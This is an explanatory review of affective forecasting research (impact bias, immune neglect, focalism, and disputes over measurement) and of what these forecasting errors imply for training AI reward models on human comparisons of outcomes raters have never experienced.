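# Affective forecasting errors in judgments of unexperienced circumstances, and what they mean for training AI on human ratings

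## How predictions of feeling are tested, and how a model learns from ratings

Affective forecasting is the prediction of one's own future feelings, for example how happy one would be a year after moving abroad. Many large decisions, such as whom to marry or which job to take, probably rest on these forecasts. Since the 1990s, psychologists have compared forecasts with people's later feelings and named several recurring errors. These errors matter for AI because developers train AI systems on people's judgments of which outcomes are better, and people can be asked to judge outcomes they have never experienced.

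### Four questions in one prediction

The question about moving abroad combines four questions, and a person can get any one of them wrong while getting the others right.

Part of a prediction about future feelings concerns events, such as whether a job will last the year or a partner will come along. Someone who expects a secure job and loses it in March has mispredicted the labour market, and their unhappiness in December is little evidence of how well they know their own emotions. In *Affective Forecasting*, a long review of the field, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) observed that until recently nearly all research on prediction had dealt with external events or people's own behaviour rather than their feelings.

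People also have to predict what the situation will be like from the inside. The migrant may know all the main facts a year ahead, such as the city, the salary and the language at work, but still picture the farewell party and the first walk through the old town, when month twelve will mostly consist of commuting and filling in a tax form in a foreign language. Wilson and Gilbert call imagining the wrong event "misconstrual". Their example is a woman who pictures a trouble-free birth and quiet hours with the baby, but has 24 hours of labour, a Caesarean section and a visit from in-laws with video cameras. A report for the Happier Lives Institute, which studies wellbeing, gives an example closer to the migrant's. People who try to judge how happy a blind person is may imagine becoming blind instead of being blind.

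Wilson and Gilbert further divide predictions of how the person will feel into whether the feeling will be good or bad (its valence), which emotions it will consist of, how strong it will be and how long it will last. Someone deciding what to work for needs to predict the strength and duration as well as the valence (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005). A feeling also rises, peaks and fades towards the person's usual level, so two people who both predict 8 out of 10 for month twelve may expect quite different years. If the migrant predicts 8 and reports 6, researchers who measure feelings only once cannot tell whether the migrant overestimated the peak or underestimated how quickly the feeling would fade.

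The last question is how good the move would be, which a mood scale can't settle. Someone may be lonelier abroad and still judge the move a good one because her children are safe there or because she can write what she likes.

### Predicted, experienced and decision utility

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguished two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and economists infer it from what people choose. Experienced utility is how good or bad an outcome feels to the person living through it, which is close to what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in 1789. They also defined predicted utility as a person's belief about the experienced utility of an outcome, which is what an affective forecast expresses.

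Experienced utility has a building block, instant utility, which is the pleasure or distress of a single moment. If *u*(*t*) stands for instant utility at time *t*, the total experienced utility of an episode lasting from 0 to *T* is

total utility = ∫₀ᵀ *u*(*t*) d*t*

or, in words, the momentary feelings added up over the whole episode. The formula requires that differences between levels of *u* mean something (going from 2 to 4 is as large a step as going from 6 to 8) and that a moment counts the same whenever it occurs. It also shows an ambiguity in the example. "How happy would you be a year after moving?" asks for *u* at one date. "Would it be a happy year?" asks for the integral, and a person could be right about either one and wrong about the other.

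People's choices can't replace reports of how they feel, because people don't always choose what will make them happiest. Kahneman and his co-authors illustrate this with a man who has profound amnesia and two toasters. The toaster on the right works normally, but the one on the left gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. He forgets the shock every time, so the next morning he has no preference between them. Judged by his choices, the two toasters have the same decision utility, although their experienced utilities differ a good deal.

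Few people have his condition, but the same logic applies to anyone who forecasts. Migrants who expect to be happy abroad make the same choice whether or not they turn out to be right, so their choice shows only what they expected. An observer who infers happiness from the choice is assuming that the forecast was correct, which is what needs testing. Kahneman and colleagues therefore treat the claim that people maximise their experienced utility as a hypothesis that may hold well in some situations and fail badly in others, and that should be checked against measurements of experience.

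They limit their analysis to cases where "a separate value judgment" has made experienced utility a relevant criterion for judging the outcome. Whether it is the right standard for calling a forecast wrong is a separate dispute.

### How a forecasting study works

The standard study has four steps. Researchers first record how people feel, as a baseline. They then ask people to forecast how they will feel at a stated time after a particular event, called the focal event. The event happens, and at the stated time the researchers ask people how they feel, using the same scale.

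Suppose the migrant rates her present happiness at 5 out of 10, predicts 8 for a year after the move, and reports 6 when the year is up. The absolute error, the gap between forecast and report, is 2 points. With the baseline rating of 5, researchers can also see that she expected a rise of 3 points and got a rise of 1. They can't tell from these ratings whether the move caused that rise, since she might have gone from 5 to 6 by staying at home. To find out, they need to compare migrants with people who did not move, ideally people who were kept from moving by chance.

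In one study, *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, researchers asked people to predict, on a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), how they would feel about a coming event shortly after it ended. The event took place about a month later. Researchers telephoned each person within eight hours of it, confirmed that it had happened, and asked the matching question about how they felt now. The wording of the two questions has to match, and researchers disagree about how much of the measured error comes from people interpreting them differently.

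Checking that the event took place addresses the first of the migrant's four questions. *“Worse than I anticipated” or “This isn’t so bad”?* studied scheduled activities and excluded the fewer than 5 percent that did not happen as planned. People could still have misconstrued the remaining activities, since a meeting can take place on time and be nothing like the one they imagined.

Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, repeated the procedure daily in ordinary life, without focusing on a single event. Each evening for a week, 209 adults rated from 0 to 100 how peaceful, excited, sad, anxious and so on they expected to feel the next day. The next day their phones prompted them up to nine times to say how they felt at that moment, and in the evening they rated the day as a whole. The researchers asked for the forecast for tomorrow before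 the rating of today, so that the rating would not influence the forecast.

With many forecasts from each person, researchers can measure relative accuracy as well as the gap between forecast and reported feeling. Relative accuracy is how well a person's forecasts match the order of her actual feelings, from worse occasions to better ones. Moeck and colleagues give the example of someone whose positive feeling is usually 50, who forecasts 80 and then reports 60. Her forecast is 20 points too high, but she correctly predicted that the day would be better than usual for her.

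Nearly all these studies rely on people's own reports, but some also check those reports against behaviour. Wilson and Gilbert describe a simulated dating game in which college students competed with another student for a hypothetical date. In one version, the experimenters offered everyone a supposedly mood-enhancing herbal drug. Some students chose the dose they would want if they lost, while others chose after learning that they had lost. Comparing these doses gives a second measure of the difference between expected and actual misery.

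### One group of people or two

The dating game used a between-person design, in which some people made the forecasts and others had the experience. In a within-person design, the same people do both. The same review describes a within-person study by Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert that used a university's housing lottery. Shortly before the university randomly assigned first-year students to houses, the students predicted their overall happiness for the following year in each of various houses. The researchers contacted them again a year later.

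Each design has a weakness that the other avoids. In a within-person study, every participant makes a forecast, and making it can alter the experience. Wilson and Gilbert note that someone who expects a superb film may enjoy it more because of that expectation, or less if the film falls short. A between-person study avoids this problem because the people who live through the event never made a forecast. But it needs two groups that are alike to begin with, which is why experimenters assign people to them at random, and it can compare only the groups' averages. It cannot show whether the people who expected to suffer most did suffer most, because no participant both predicted and reported their feelings.

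Researchers who want to compare errors across many studies face a more mundane problem. One team uses a 7-point scale and another a 100-point scale, so 2 points on the first may be a larger error than 10 on the second. The usual remedy is to divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around their average. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, sets out the formulas. For two separate groups with means *M*₁ and *M*₂, the result is Cohen's *d*:

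*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation pooled from both groups. In small samples *d* runs slightly too high. Hedges's *g* corrects for this by shrinking it according to the numbers of people, *n*₁ and *n*₂:

*g* = *d* × (1 − 3 / (4(*n*₁ + *n*₂) − 9))

In a hypothetical study, ten forecasters give an average prediction of 8.7 (standard deviation 0.82), and ten other people who live through the event report an average of 7.7 (standard deviation 0.95). The pooled standard deviation is about 0.89, so *d* is 1 / 0.89, or about 1.13. Multiplying by the correction factor, 1 − 3/71 or about 0.96, gives a *g* of 1.08, which means the forecasters' average is roughly one standard deviation above the average of those who had the experience. With a hundred people in each group, the correction would hardly matter, and *g* would be 1.12.

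By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, though Lakens calls these benchmarks arbitrary. Effect sizes from the two designs may not be comparable, because when the same people give both numbers, some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the differences between each person's forecast and report. If the two sets of answers in the example came from the same ten people and correlated at 0.8, this smaller divisor would give an uncorrected effect of about 1.74 instead of 1.13, even though the gap between forecast and report would still be one point.

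### How human comparisons train a value model

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, it receives a number (the reward), and training adjusts it so that actions with high reward become more frequent. Somebody has to write the rule that sets the reward, which is easy for chess. But nobody knows how to write a formula for success for a household robot or a helpful conversation, and a program trained on a poor formula tends to score well in ways its designers didn't want.

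*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the alternative, which replaces the hand-written rule with people's judgments. In its simplest form, raters see two candidates, such as two replies to the same request, and pick the one they think is better. Developers collect many such choices and fit a reward model to them, which is a separate program that gives each candidate a single numerical score. The scores are meaningless at first. Fitting adjusts the model so that the candidate the rater chose scores higher than the one the rater rejected, using a formula that turns the difference between the two scores into a probability of choice. If the fitting goes well, the model also predicts choices between pairs that no rater has seen.

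The developers then train the AI system. It produces candidate outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Human raters need not look at most of these outputs, which is a large part of the method's appeal because a limited number of human choices can guide a much larger amount of training. Some newer methods train the system directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and raters can also give rankings, numerical scores or written corrections. In all these versions, the training objective comes from human judgment. "Value model" is the broader term for any learned function that scores outcomes by how good people are estimated to find them, and a reward model is the usual example.

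Raters need little foresight for much of what they judge, because they can read the reply or watch the robot pick up the cup. They need more when the options describe outcomes they have never experienced. For example, a rater who has never lived abroad might have to choose between a year in Lisbon on a lower salary and a year at home with a promotion. In *Prospection*, Gilbert and Wilson (2007) hold that people predict the pleasure or pain of events they have never experienced by simulating them in their minds. Gilbert and Wilson (2009) break this into steps in *Why the brain talks to itself*. The brain produces a preview of the event, the preview triggers a feeling in the present, and the person bases a prediction on that feeling. If the rater's choice depends on how happy she thinks each year would be, she is making an affective forecast, even though she wasn't asked for one.

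Her choice may also reflect something other than a forecast of feeling. She might judge that the year in Lisbon would be better because she thinks people ought to see something of the world, whatever it does to their mood. The training data record only the choice, which is at best a measure of decision utility, so they don't distinguish a rater who picked Lisbon on principle from one who expected to be happy there. They also contain no report from month twelve against which to check the forecast.

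## Impact bias: expecting events to matter more, and for longer, than they do

When researchers do collect the later report, they usually find it milder than the forecast. People overestimate how unhappy a bad event will leave them and, less consistently, how happy a good event will leave them. Psychologists call this tendency impact bias.

People can overestimate how strongly they will feel about an event at first, how long the feeling will last, or how much the event will affect their general mood, meaning how happy they are overall. General mood depends on how often a person thinks about the event as well as on how good or bad the thought feels. A football fan may correctly predict that remembering Saturday's win will cheer her up but overestimate how happy she will be on Monday, because by then she will hardly think about the match.

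Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, called the error "durability bias" because they thought people judged the strength of a feeling fairly well and mainly misjudged how long it would last. Most of their questions were about general happiness at a single later date, so the answers can't separate strength from duration. A study of learner drivers by Finkenauer and colleagues, described in *Time heals all wounds?* (Crawford and Marsh, 2023), suggests that people misjudge both. The learners, especially those who failed the test, predicted stronger and longer-lasting feelings than they later had. They expected the feelings to fade at a steady rate and greatly underestimated how fast they would fade.

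### Break-ups, tenure and an election

Gilbert and colleagues first studied events outside the laboratory. In three studies, they asked people to rate their general happiness from 1 to 7 and asked for forecasts on the same scale. The averages are below, with the number of respondents for each in brackets.

| Event | Time since the event | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up | up to 2 months | 3.89 (194) | 5.42 (36) |
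| New relationship | up to 6 months | 5.79 (334) | 5.91 (57) |
| Tenure refused | 1–5 years | 3.42 (33) | 4.71 (7) |
| Tenure refused | 6–10 years | 4.97 (33) | 5.23 (13) |
| Tenure granted | 1–5 years | 5.90 (33) | 5.24 (25) |
| Tenure granted | 6–10 years | 5.65 (33) | 5.82 (22) |
| Own candidate lost | 1 month | 4.07 (15) | 5.33 (15) |
| Own candidate won | 1 month | 4.90 (10) | 4.40 (10) |

The break-up study used 532 psychology students at the University of Texas at Austin. Those who had never been through a break-up predicted that, two months after one, they would be about a point and a half less happy than recently separated students said they were. The forecasters' own happiness averaged 5.27 at the time, and the separated students were about as happy. Single students' forecasts of how happy they would be six months into a relationship were about right. But the students who forecast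 a break-up were not the same students who had been through one. The forecasters may have stayed with their partners because they would have taken a separation badly. They may also have imagined being left, while some of the separated students had ended the relationship themselves.

The next study avoided that ambiguity, because hardly any assistant professor wants to be refused tenure. Current assistant professors at the same university expected to be nearly 2.5 points less happy over the first five years if they were refused tenure than if they got it. Among former assistant professors, the difference between the two groups was about half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The forecasts for years six to ten were close to what former assistant professors reported, so the current ones knew they would recover but expected it to take longer than it did. The evidence is thin, however.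 The average for recent refusals comes from seven people, too few to show that being refused tenure does no lasting harm, and only about a third of the current assistant professors answered the questionnaire. Those who dreaded refusal most may also have worked hardest to avoid it, in which case the people who were refused tenure would tend to be those who dreaded it less.

The election study dealt with this problem by following the same people through an event they could not control. In 1994 an experimenter stopped 57 voters as they left a polling station and asked how happy they would be a month after the Texas governor's election if their candidate won and if their candidate lost. George Bush beat Ann Richards. A month later the researchers reached only 25 of the voters. (The paper's table lists 15 Richards supporters and 10 Bush supporters, but its text reverses the numbers.) The Richards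 supporters had expected their happiness to drop from 5.00 to 4.07, but they reported 5.33. Their rating of how good a governor Bush would be also rose, from 2.93 to 3.60, although they had predicted no change and he had not yet taken office.

Across the three studies, Gilbert and colleagues found that the average size of the bias was a correlation of about 0.4 for bad events and between 0.02 and 0.12 for good ones. This difference would arise if people overlook their own ability to cope, since they have nothing to cope with after good news. It would also arise if losing a partner or a job is a bigger event than gaining one, so the researchers needed experiments to distinguish the two explanations.

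### How the experiments isolated immune neglect

People often recover from a setback by explaining it away, for example by telling themselves that the examiner was unfair or that the job would have been dull. Gilbert and colleagues called these habits the "psychological immune system", and called people's failure to foresee its effects "immune neglect".

Researchers tested for immune neglect, the failure to account for one's own coping when predicting feelings, by staging bad events in two versions, one easy to explain away and one hard. People who foresee their own coping should expect to feel better after the easy version. If forecasters predict the same feeling for both versions, but people who go through the event feel better after the easy one, the forecasters have left out coping. A general habit of exaggerating bad news would make both forecasts too gloomy, but it wouldn't explain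 why forecasters failed to tell the two versions apart.

The most informative of these experiments used data from 78 female students who applied for a task that paid $25 for trying products and giving opinions on them. Each applicant answered interview questions into a microphone. The experimenters told half of them that one business student would decide alone, based on answers to questions that had little to do with the job. They told the others that three business students would hear answers to clearly relevant questions, and would reject an applicant only if all three independently agreed. Every applicant then received a rejection letter.

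Half the applicants had forecast their reactions beforehand on a 10-point scale. They expected to be about 2 points below their starting level ten minutes after a rejection, whether the decision was fair (2.00) or unfair (1.90). After ten minutes, those with the fair decision were down 1.26 points and those with the unfair decision were back at their starting level. Applicants who had made no forecast showed a similar pattern, so forecasting had probably not altered the experience. The forecasters had also expected to be down 2.1 points immediately after reading the letter, but were down only 0.7 (fair) or 0.4 (unfair). They therefore overestimated the initial intensity of the disappointment, even though Gilbert and colleagues present the experiment as one about duration.

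Nothing much happened to the applicants during those ten minutes, and they knew exactly what a rejection involved, so distraction and a mistaken picture of the event are both poor explanations for the forecasting error. The statistical evidence is weaker than the averages make it look. The difference between fair and unfair rejections at ten minutes was significant (*p* = 0.018, where *p* is the chance of a result at least this large if there were no real difference), but the broader test of whether forecasts and experiences followed different patterns over time was not (*p* = 0.181).

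Exaggerating a feeling is a different mistake from failing to tell two situations apart. An applicant who expects to feel equally bad after either decision has no basis for judging which she would mind more. A rater asked to compare two hypothetical setbacks for a training dataset could have the same problem.

In another experiment, students learned that a personality test had put them in the most mundane of three types. Some were told that a computer program had classified them, others that two experienced clinicians had agreed on the result. Gilbert and colleagues expected students who thought well of themselves to shrug off the computer's result more easily. On a 7-point happiness scale, forecasters with high self-regard predicted 3.40 after the computer's result and 4.36 after the clinicians', a difference that could easily be chance. Five minutes after getting the result, students with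 high self-regard reported 5.31 and 3.80. They felt much better than forecast after the computer's result and, if anything, slightly worse than forecast after the clinicians'. Two of these four averages come from only five students each. Among students with a low opinion of themselves, the source made no difference to predicted or reported happiness.

The remaining experiment used a newspaper story about a baby who suffocated when a playpen collapsed. The hypothesis was that readers get over such news partly by finding someone to blame. In one version the babysitter had forgotten the safety catch and left the child alone for an hour, and in the other everyone had been careful. Female students who read a summary expected their fear and worry to rise by 2.21 points on a 9-point scale when there was someone to blame and by 2.42 when there was not. Those who read the full story reported rises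 of 0.12 when there was someone to blame and 1.34 when there was not. But in the blame version, the baby also had severe brain damage and only two or three years to live, which may have made his death less upsetting to readers.

### Football fans and the rest of the week

A different explanation for exaggerated forecasts is focalism, which Wilson and Gilbert define as overestimating how much we will think about an event and underestimating how much other events will influence our thoughts and feelings. For example, a sports fan predicting how happy a win will make them pictures the win but not the work deadline or car repair that will also take up their attention.

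Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, tested this on students who followed football at two rival universities, Virginia and Virginia Tech. A month or two before the teams' 1995 match, 88 fans predicted how happy they would be in general, on a 9-point scale, on the day of the match and each of the next seven days, if their team won and if it lost. They expected the result to affect them for several days. They also predicted how much they would think about the match.

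Two years later the researchers asked 263 other fans how happy they were on the Mondays and Tuesdays after several matches. Saturday's result made almost no difference. Virginia students' happiness was 0.13 points above its usual level after a loss and 0.04 points below it after a win. When Virginia beat Virginia Tech, the two sets of fans did not differ reliably in how much their happiness had changed. Some of the students listed what they had been thinking about that day, and only 3 of their 283 answers mentioned Saturday's match.

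Those lists are the main evidence that fans overestimate how much they will think about a match, but the evidence is indirect. The forecasts came from students who used a rating scale in 1995, and the lists came from different students who answered an open question in 1997. Fans could also have had passing thoughts about the match that they didn't write down, though 1 percent is still very little.

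If people exaggerate because they forget the rest of the week, reminding them of it should reduce the exaggeration. About half the 1995 fans first completed what looked like a separate study, in which they planned an ordinary day shortly after the match. They estimated how many hours they would spend on ten activities, such as classes, studying and meals, then wrote down what they would be doing in each of the 24 hours. Fans who did this diary exercise predicted that they would think less about the match in the following days, and that it would affect their happiness less, than the other fans did.

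To test whether the milder forecasts were also more accurate, Wilson and colleagues followed 27 Virginia fans through a 1996 match, which Virginia won. Fans who had not done the diary exercise expected to be 1.43 points above their usual level the next day and were 0.14 below it, an error of 1.57 points. Fans who had done it expected to be 0.08 above and were 0.54 below, an error of 0.62, which is less than half as large. With so few people, the difference between the two errors was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10). The fans who did the exercise had also started out somewhat happier, at 7.46 against 6.71 on a scale that ended at 9, so they had less room to predict a rise.

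The exercise could work by reminding people that they will be distracted, or by reminding them of feelings that will offset the joy or gloom. Wilson and colleagues asked 73 students to imagine a disaster in which seven astronauts died. Some first planned a day of emotionally neutral activities such as cooking, and others planned a day that mixed pleasant and unpleasant ones. Both kinds of planning moderated the forecasts about equally, which suggests that the exercise works through distraction. In another experiment, students imagined that the United States had won a war. Those who had first planned a typical weekday expected their happiness to rise by 1.08 points, compared with 2.16 for those who had not. Since neither event took place, these experiments show only that the exercise makes forecasts milder. Wilson and colleagues doubt that it would moderate forecasts as much for someone imagining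 a lottery win or paralysis.

One objection to the football results is that a fan asked to forecast her happiness "after the match" may take this to mean her happiness when she thinks about the match. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) develops this argument in detail. Wilson and colleagues had already tried to address it by asking 15 students how often they would be in good and bad moods after a 1998 match, which Virginia also won. The students still expected to be in good moods more often than they were (7.80 against 6.47) and in bad moods less often (1.80 against 3.53).

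### Telling the two causes apart

Immune neglect and focalism often push a forecast in the same direction. The Richards supporters had come round to Bush, and they had also had a month of other things to think about, so either cause could explain why they were happier than they had predicted. Other cases can separate the two. Immune neglect applies only when people have something to cope with, so it should make them too gloomy about bad events, especially those they can easily explain away. This error can appear within minutes, while the event is still on their minds. Focalism applies whenever other things compete for people's attention, so it should distort forecasts about good events too. Its effect should grow as ordinary life resumes, and shrink if forecasters remember what else they will be doing.

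Good events are therefore the better test of focalism. Newly tenured professors were less happy than their colleagues had predicted, and fans whose team won were also less happy than predicted. Wilson and colleagues also report a survey around the 1996 presidential election, in which Democrats expected to be substantially happier the week after Bill Clinton won but were no happier than before. Immune neglect can't explain this, because they had no disappointment to recover from. Republicans in the same survey repeated the Texas result: they expected to be much less happy but were only slightly less happy.

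Some exaggeration probably has neither cause. Gilbert and colleagues list others, including mistaken beliefs about what makes people happy and a tendency to imagine the first reaction and then adjust too little for the passage of time. Exaggerated forecasts can also motivate people, as when a student gets herself to study by thinking that failing tomorrow's algebra test would ruin her life.

A more recent experiment compared forecasts with feelings over a few seconds, which leaves little time for distraction or rationalisation. In *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases*, Loisel-Fleuriot, Fovet and colleagues (2023) had 30 adults read and hear short descriptions of 45 scenes, such as a day at the beach, and predict how pleasant and how arousing each would be. The participants then watched each scene for 20 seconds in a virtual reality headset. They had predicted stronger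 feelings than they reported for both pleasant and unpleasant scenes, while predicted and reported arousal matched for neutral scenes. This extends the evidence for the bias to many different scenes judged by the same people. But the participants did not know when they made their forecasts that they would see the scenes as videos, and a virtual spider is less alarming than a real one. Part of the gap may therefore arise because they predicted their reactions to real events and then reported their reactions to videos.

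Forecasts can be accurate when the event has already happened. Doré, Meksin and colleagues (2016) asked people after the September 11 attacks to predict how they would later feel about them, and found the predictions "strikingly accurate". People forecasting after an event no longer have to guess what it will be like or how they will first react.

### Why people repeat the error

Failing at something and getting over it seems to reduce impact bias less than one might expect. Crawford and Marsh cite research by Ayton and colleagues in which people who had already failed a driving test predicted their feelings about the next one no more accurately than people who had not.

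Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people get little clear feedback on their forecasts, which are seldom precise enough to be proved wrong. People also avoid the things they dread, so they never find out that they would have coped, but they seek out the things they expect to enjoy and are sometimes let down. This could be another reason why the bias is stronger for bad events. When people do notice an error, they may draw too narrow a lesson from it. Someone who copes with a roller coaster better than she expected may conclude that it was lower than it looked from the ground, and not that she generally underestimates how well she copes.

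People also miss the error because they misremember their predictions. Meyvis and colleagues (2010), in *Why don't we learn to accurately forecast feelings?*, studied a Super Bowl defeat, a presidential election, an important purchase and eating sweets. People mispredicted their feelings, then remembered their predictions as more accurate than they had been, because they started from their current feelings when recalling what they had forecast. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes Philadelphia Eagles fans who said beforehand that they would hate to see the New England Patriots win. After the Patriots won, the fans shrugged it off and said they had always known they would be fine.

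People can also misremember how they felt. In the 1996 election research, people later overestimated how happy they had been after the result, though by less than they had in their forecasts. Someone who remembers their forecast as closer to the experience than it was, or the experience as closer to the forecast, will underestimate how wrong the forecast was.

General beliefs about emotion don't correct the mistake either. Crawford and Marsh gave people descriptions of events such as a new job or a parents' divorce and asked how the feelings would change over a week, a month and a year. They expected good feelings to fade more in the short term and bad feelings to fade more in the long term. Diary research on remembered events finds that bad feelings fade both faster and more than good ones, and the difference can appear within 12 hours.

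Not knowing how well they cope may even help people. Gilbert and colleagues point out that someone who softens a possible rejection by deciding in advance that the job is nothing special also spoils the pleasure of getting it. Someone who fully expected to be content with any outcome might not try very hard for a better one.

The error shrinks when people compare their forecasts with what they then felt. People with claustrophobia overestimate how frightened they will be in a small space, but when researchers had them repeatedly predict their fear and then experience it, their predictions became more accurate within a few trials. Meyvis and colleagues studied ordinary events and found that the people who misremembered their forecasts most were the least likely to adjust the next one. Reminding people of what they had predicted helped them learn.

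## Accuracy of size and accuracy of order: what the forecasting studies measure

Comparing a forecast with a later report makes sense only if both describe the same feeling. Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that in most studies the two describe different feelings. As in the football studies, people who have just imagined an event and are asked how happy they will be "in general" may instead predict how they will feel when they think about the event. The later question does not mention the event, so people report their general mood.

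People's everyday feelings can be very different from their feelings about a particular event. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which people kept electronic diaries of their feelings a few months before and after the September 11 attacks. Their everyday feelings were no different after the attacks, but when researchers asked them about the attacks, they said they felt intensely anxious, sad and angry.

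Levine and colleagues suspected that many people misunderstand the question and may be right about the feeling they do predict. In focalism, by contrast, people understand that the question is about their general mood but predict that mood wrongly.

### Two questions about the same election

Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, students in California, Texas and Washington, DC imagined that Barack Obama had won and predicted, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy they would be a few days later. Half of them, chosen at random, predicted their happiness in general, and the other half predicted how happy they would feel about Obama's victory. One to three days after he won, the researchers randomly assigned the students again to report either their happiness in general or their happiness about his victory. The analysis covered the 394 students who preferred either Obama or his opponent,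 John McCain.

People made almost the same forecast whether they were asked how happy they would be in general or how happy they would be about the result. Obama supporters predicted 7.43 and 7.50, and McCain supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06. How accurate these forecasts appeared depended heavily on the wording of the later question. When the researchers asked about general happiness, Obama supporters were less happy than they had predicted (*g* = 0.48) and McCain supporters were much happier (*g* = 1.44). When they asked about Obama's victory, his supporters were slightly happier than predicted (*g* = 0.17), and McCain supporters were about as unhappy as they had expected (*g* = 0.05). The accurate forecasts about the September 11 attacks that Doré and colleagues collected fit this pattern, because they too concerned people's feelings about the event itself.

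Focalism could still explain why the two forecasts were the same, so Levine and colleagues asked another 200 students what they thought the question meant. The students first predicted how happy they would be if their candidate won the next election. Those who had answered the general question then chose between two interpretations of it, twice, with different wording each time. In the first choice, 75 percent said the question was about their feelings about the result, and in the second, 81 percent did. Students who read it this way predicted modestly more happiness than those who read it correctly (7.74 against 7.04 in the first choice).

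If misreading inflates the error, a clearer question should reduce it. Levine and colleagues tested this with students about to take a psychology exam. Before the general question, half of the students answered how happy they would feel about their grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Having just answered a question about the grade, they were unlikely to read the general question as a repeat of it.

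Most of the students (77 percent) got a lower grade than they expected. Of these, those who received only the usual question predicted a general happiness of 4.42 and reported 6.36, an error of 1.94 points. Those who received the two short extra questions predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, an error of 0.63. The extra questions removed about two thirds of the error. The second group also predicted their feelings about the grade itself quite accurately (4.34 against 4.04).

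The reason the extra questions worked is less clear. In a follow-up with 163 students, they reduced the share who misread the general question from 63 to 39 percent and raised the average forecast for a disappointing grade from 3.48 to 4.94. But Levine and colleagues estimated that the change in interpretation accounted for only 0.14 points of that 1.46-point rise. A choice between two interpretations is a crude measure of what people had in mind, so the true share may be larger. Even so, the extra questions probably did more than correct a misreading.

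### What the combined studies show

Levine and colleagues also combined the results of 84 forecasting studies with 9,870 participants. Overall, people predicted stronger feelings than they later reported (*g* = 0.55). The researchers then grouped the results by whether the later question mentioned the event and whether people answered it immediately after the event. They reasoned that people who have just been through an event are still thinking about it, even if the question doesn't mention it.

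| Later question | When people answered | Overprediction (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | after a delay | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| General | immediately | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.36 |
| About the event | after a delay | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.78 |
| About the event | immediately | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.26 |

Only the first group shows a statistically significant bias, but people in the other three groups were not necessarily accurate. The estimate for delayed questions about the event comes from seven studies, and its interval runs from no bias to a bias about as large as the first group's. This group matters most for the claim that people can predict how they will feel when they think back on an event.

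Wilson and Gilbert argued in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted their claim, used a faulty classification, merged conditions meant to produce opposite effects, and miscoded some of the studies they included. When Wilson and Gilbert removed the conditions designed to reduce the bias, the estimate for delayed questions about the event rose from 0.37 to 0.53 and became statistically significant. When they recoded the studies with immediate questions about the event, the estimate for those rose from about zero to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies.

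Some of these differences come from judgement calls about single studies. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) objected that Wilson and Gilbert had counted a spring-break holiday as a good event for forecasts of positive feelings and as a bad event for forecasts of negative ones. Under that rule, a traveller who overpredicts both the fun and the irritation has exaggerated twice, whereas the two errors cancel out if the holiday counts as a good event for both.

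The two sides also disagreed about what "immediately" means. In the earlier experiment with the newspaper story about a baby's death, readers answered questions about how well written the story was before they rated their feelings. Wilson and Gilbert thought these readers must still have been thinking about the baby. Levine and colleagues tested this with a similar story. On a 9-point scale of feeling bad, people who read only a summary predicted an average of 4.92. Those who read the full story and rated their feelings straight away averaged 4.33, a difference small enough to be chance (*g* = 0.29). The average was 3.41 for those who first answered questions about the writing, and 2.93 for those who first watched a neutral two-minute video (an overprediction of *g* = 1.06). This supports treating even a brief interruption as a delay, but it also means that a forecast can be roughly right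 about how people feel at first and well off two minutes later.

Both sides accept that people overpredict how much an event will affect their general mood after some time has passed. In the exam study, a clearer question reduced this error but did not remove it. The error is larger for delayed general questions than for the other kinds, even after Wilson and Gilbert's changes. The two sides have not settled whether people also overpredict their feelings about the event itself. For immediate questions, the estimated error ranges from zero to about half a standard deviation, depending on how researchers code a handful of studies. Levine and colleagues accept that people sometimes overpredict and sometimes underpredict these feelings.

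The two sides also disagree about how much this accuracy matters. If people expect to think about an event more than they will, they are still overestimating its effect on their lives. Levine and colleagues reply that the strength of a feeling can be a better guide to action than its effect on everyday mood. Years after losing a child, parents may feel extreme distress only on the rare occasions when they think about the death. But the recovery in their general mood gives them no reason to be less careful with their other children.

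### Predicting who will feel worse

Mathieu and Gosling (2012) examined relative accuracy rather than the size of the error. They reanalysed the raw data from 16 studies with 1,074 participants, who had each forecast their feelings about an event and later reported them. Their measure compares different people, not the same person on better and worse days.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, Gosling gives the example of an HIV clinic whose clients are generally less upset by a positive test than they expected. The clinic can't rely on their forecasts to tell how upset they will be, but it could still use them to decide who is likely to need a counsellor most.

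How well this would work depends on the correlation between forecasts and later feelings, which averaged 0.28 across the 16 studies. At that level, forecasts account for about 8 percent of the variance in later feelings. If forecasts and feelings both follow a bell curve and the clinic compares two clients chosen at random, the one who predicted feeling worse will actually feel worse about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The clinic would therefore often send the counsellor to the wrong person.

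In the 2008 election study, the correlation between forecast and report was 0.89 among students who reported their feelings about Obama's victory. This seems to show much better relative accuracy, but the figure combines supporters of both candidates, who were almost certain to feel differently. Obama supporters predicted about 7.5 and McCain supporters about 3, so anyone who knew which candidate each student preferred could have put most of them in roughly the right order.

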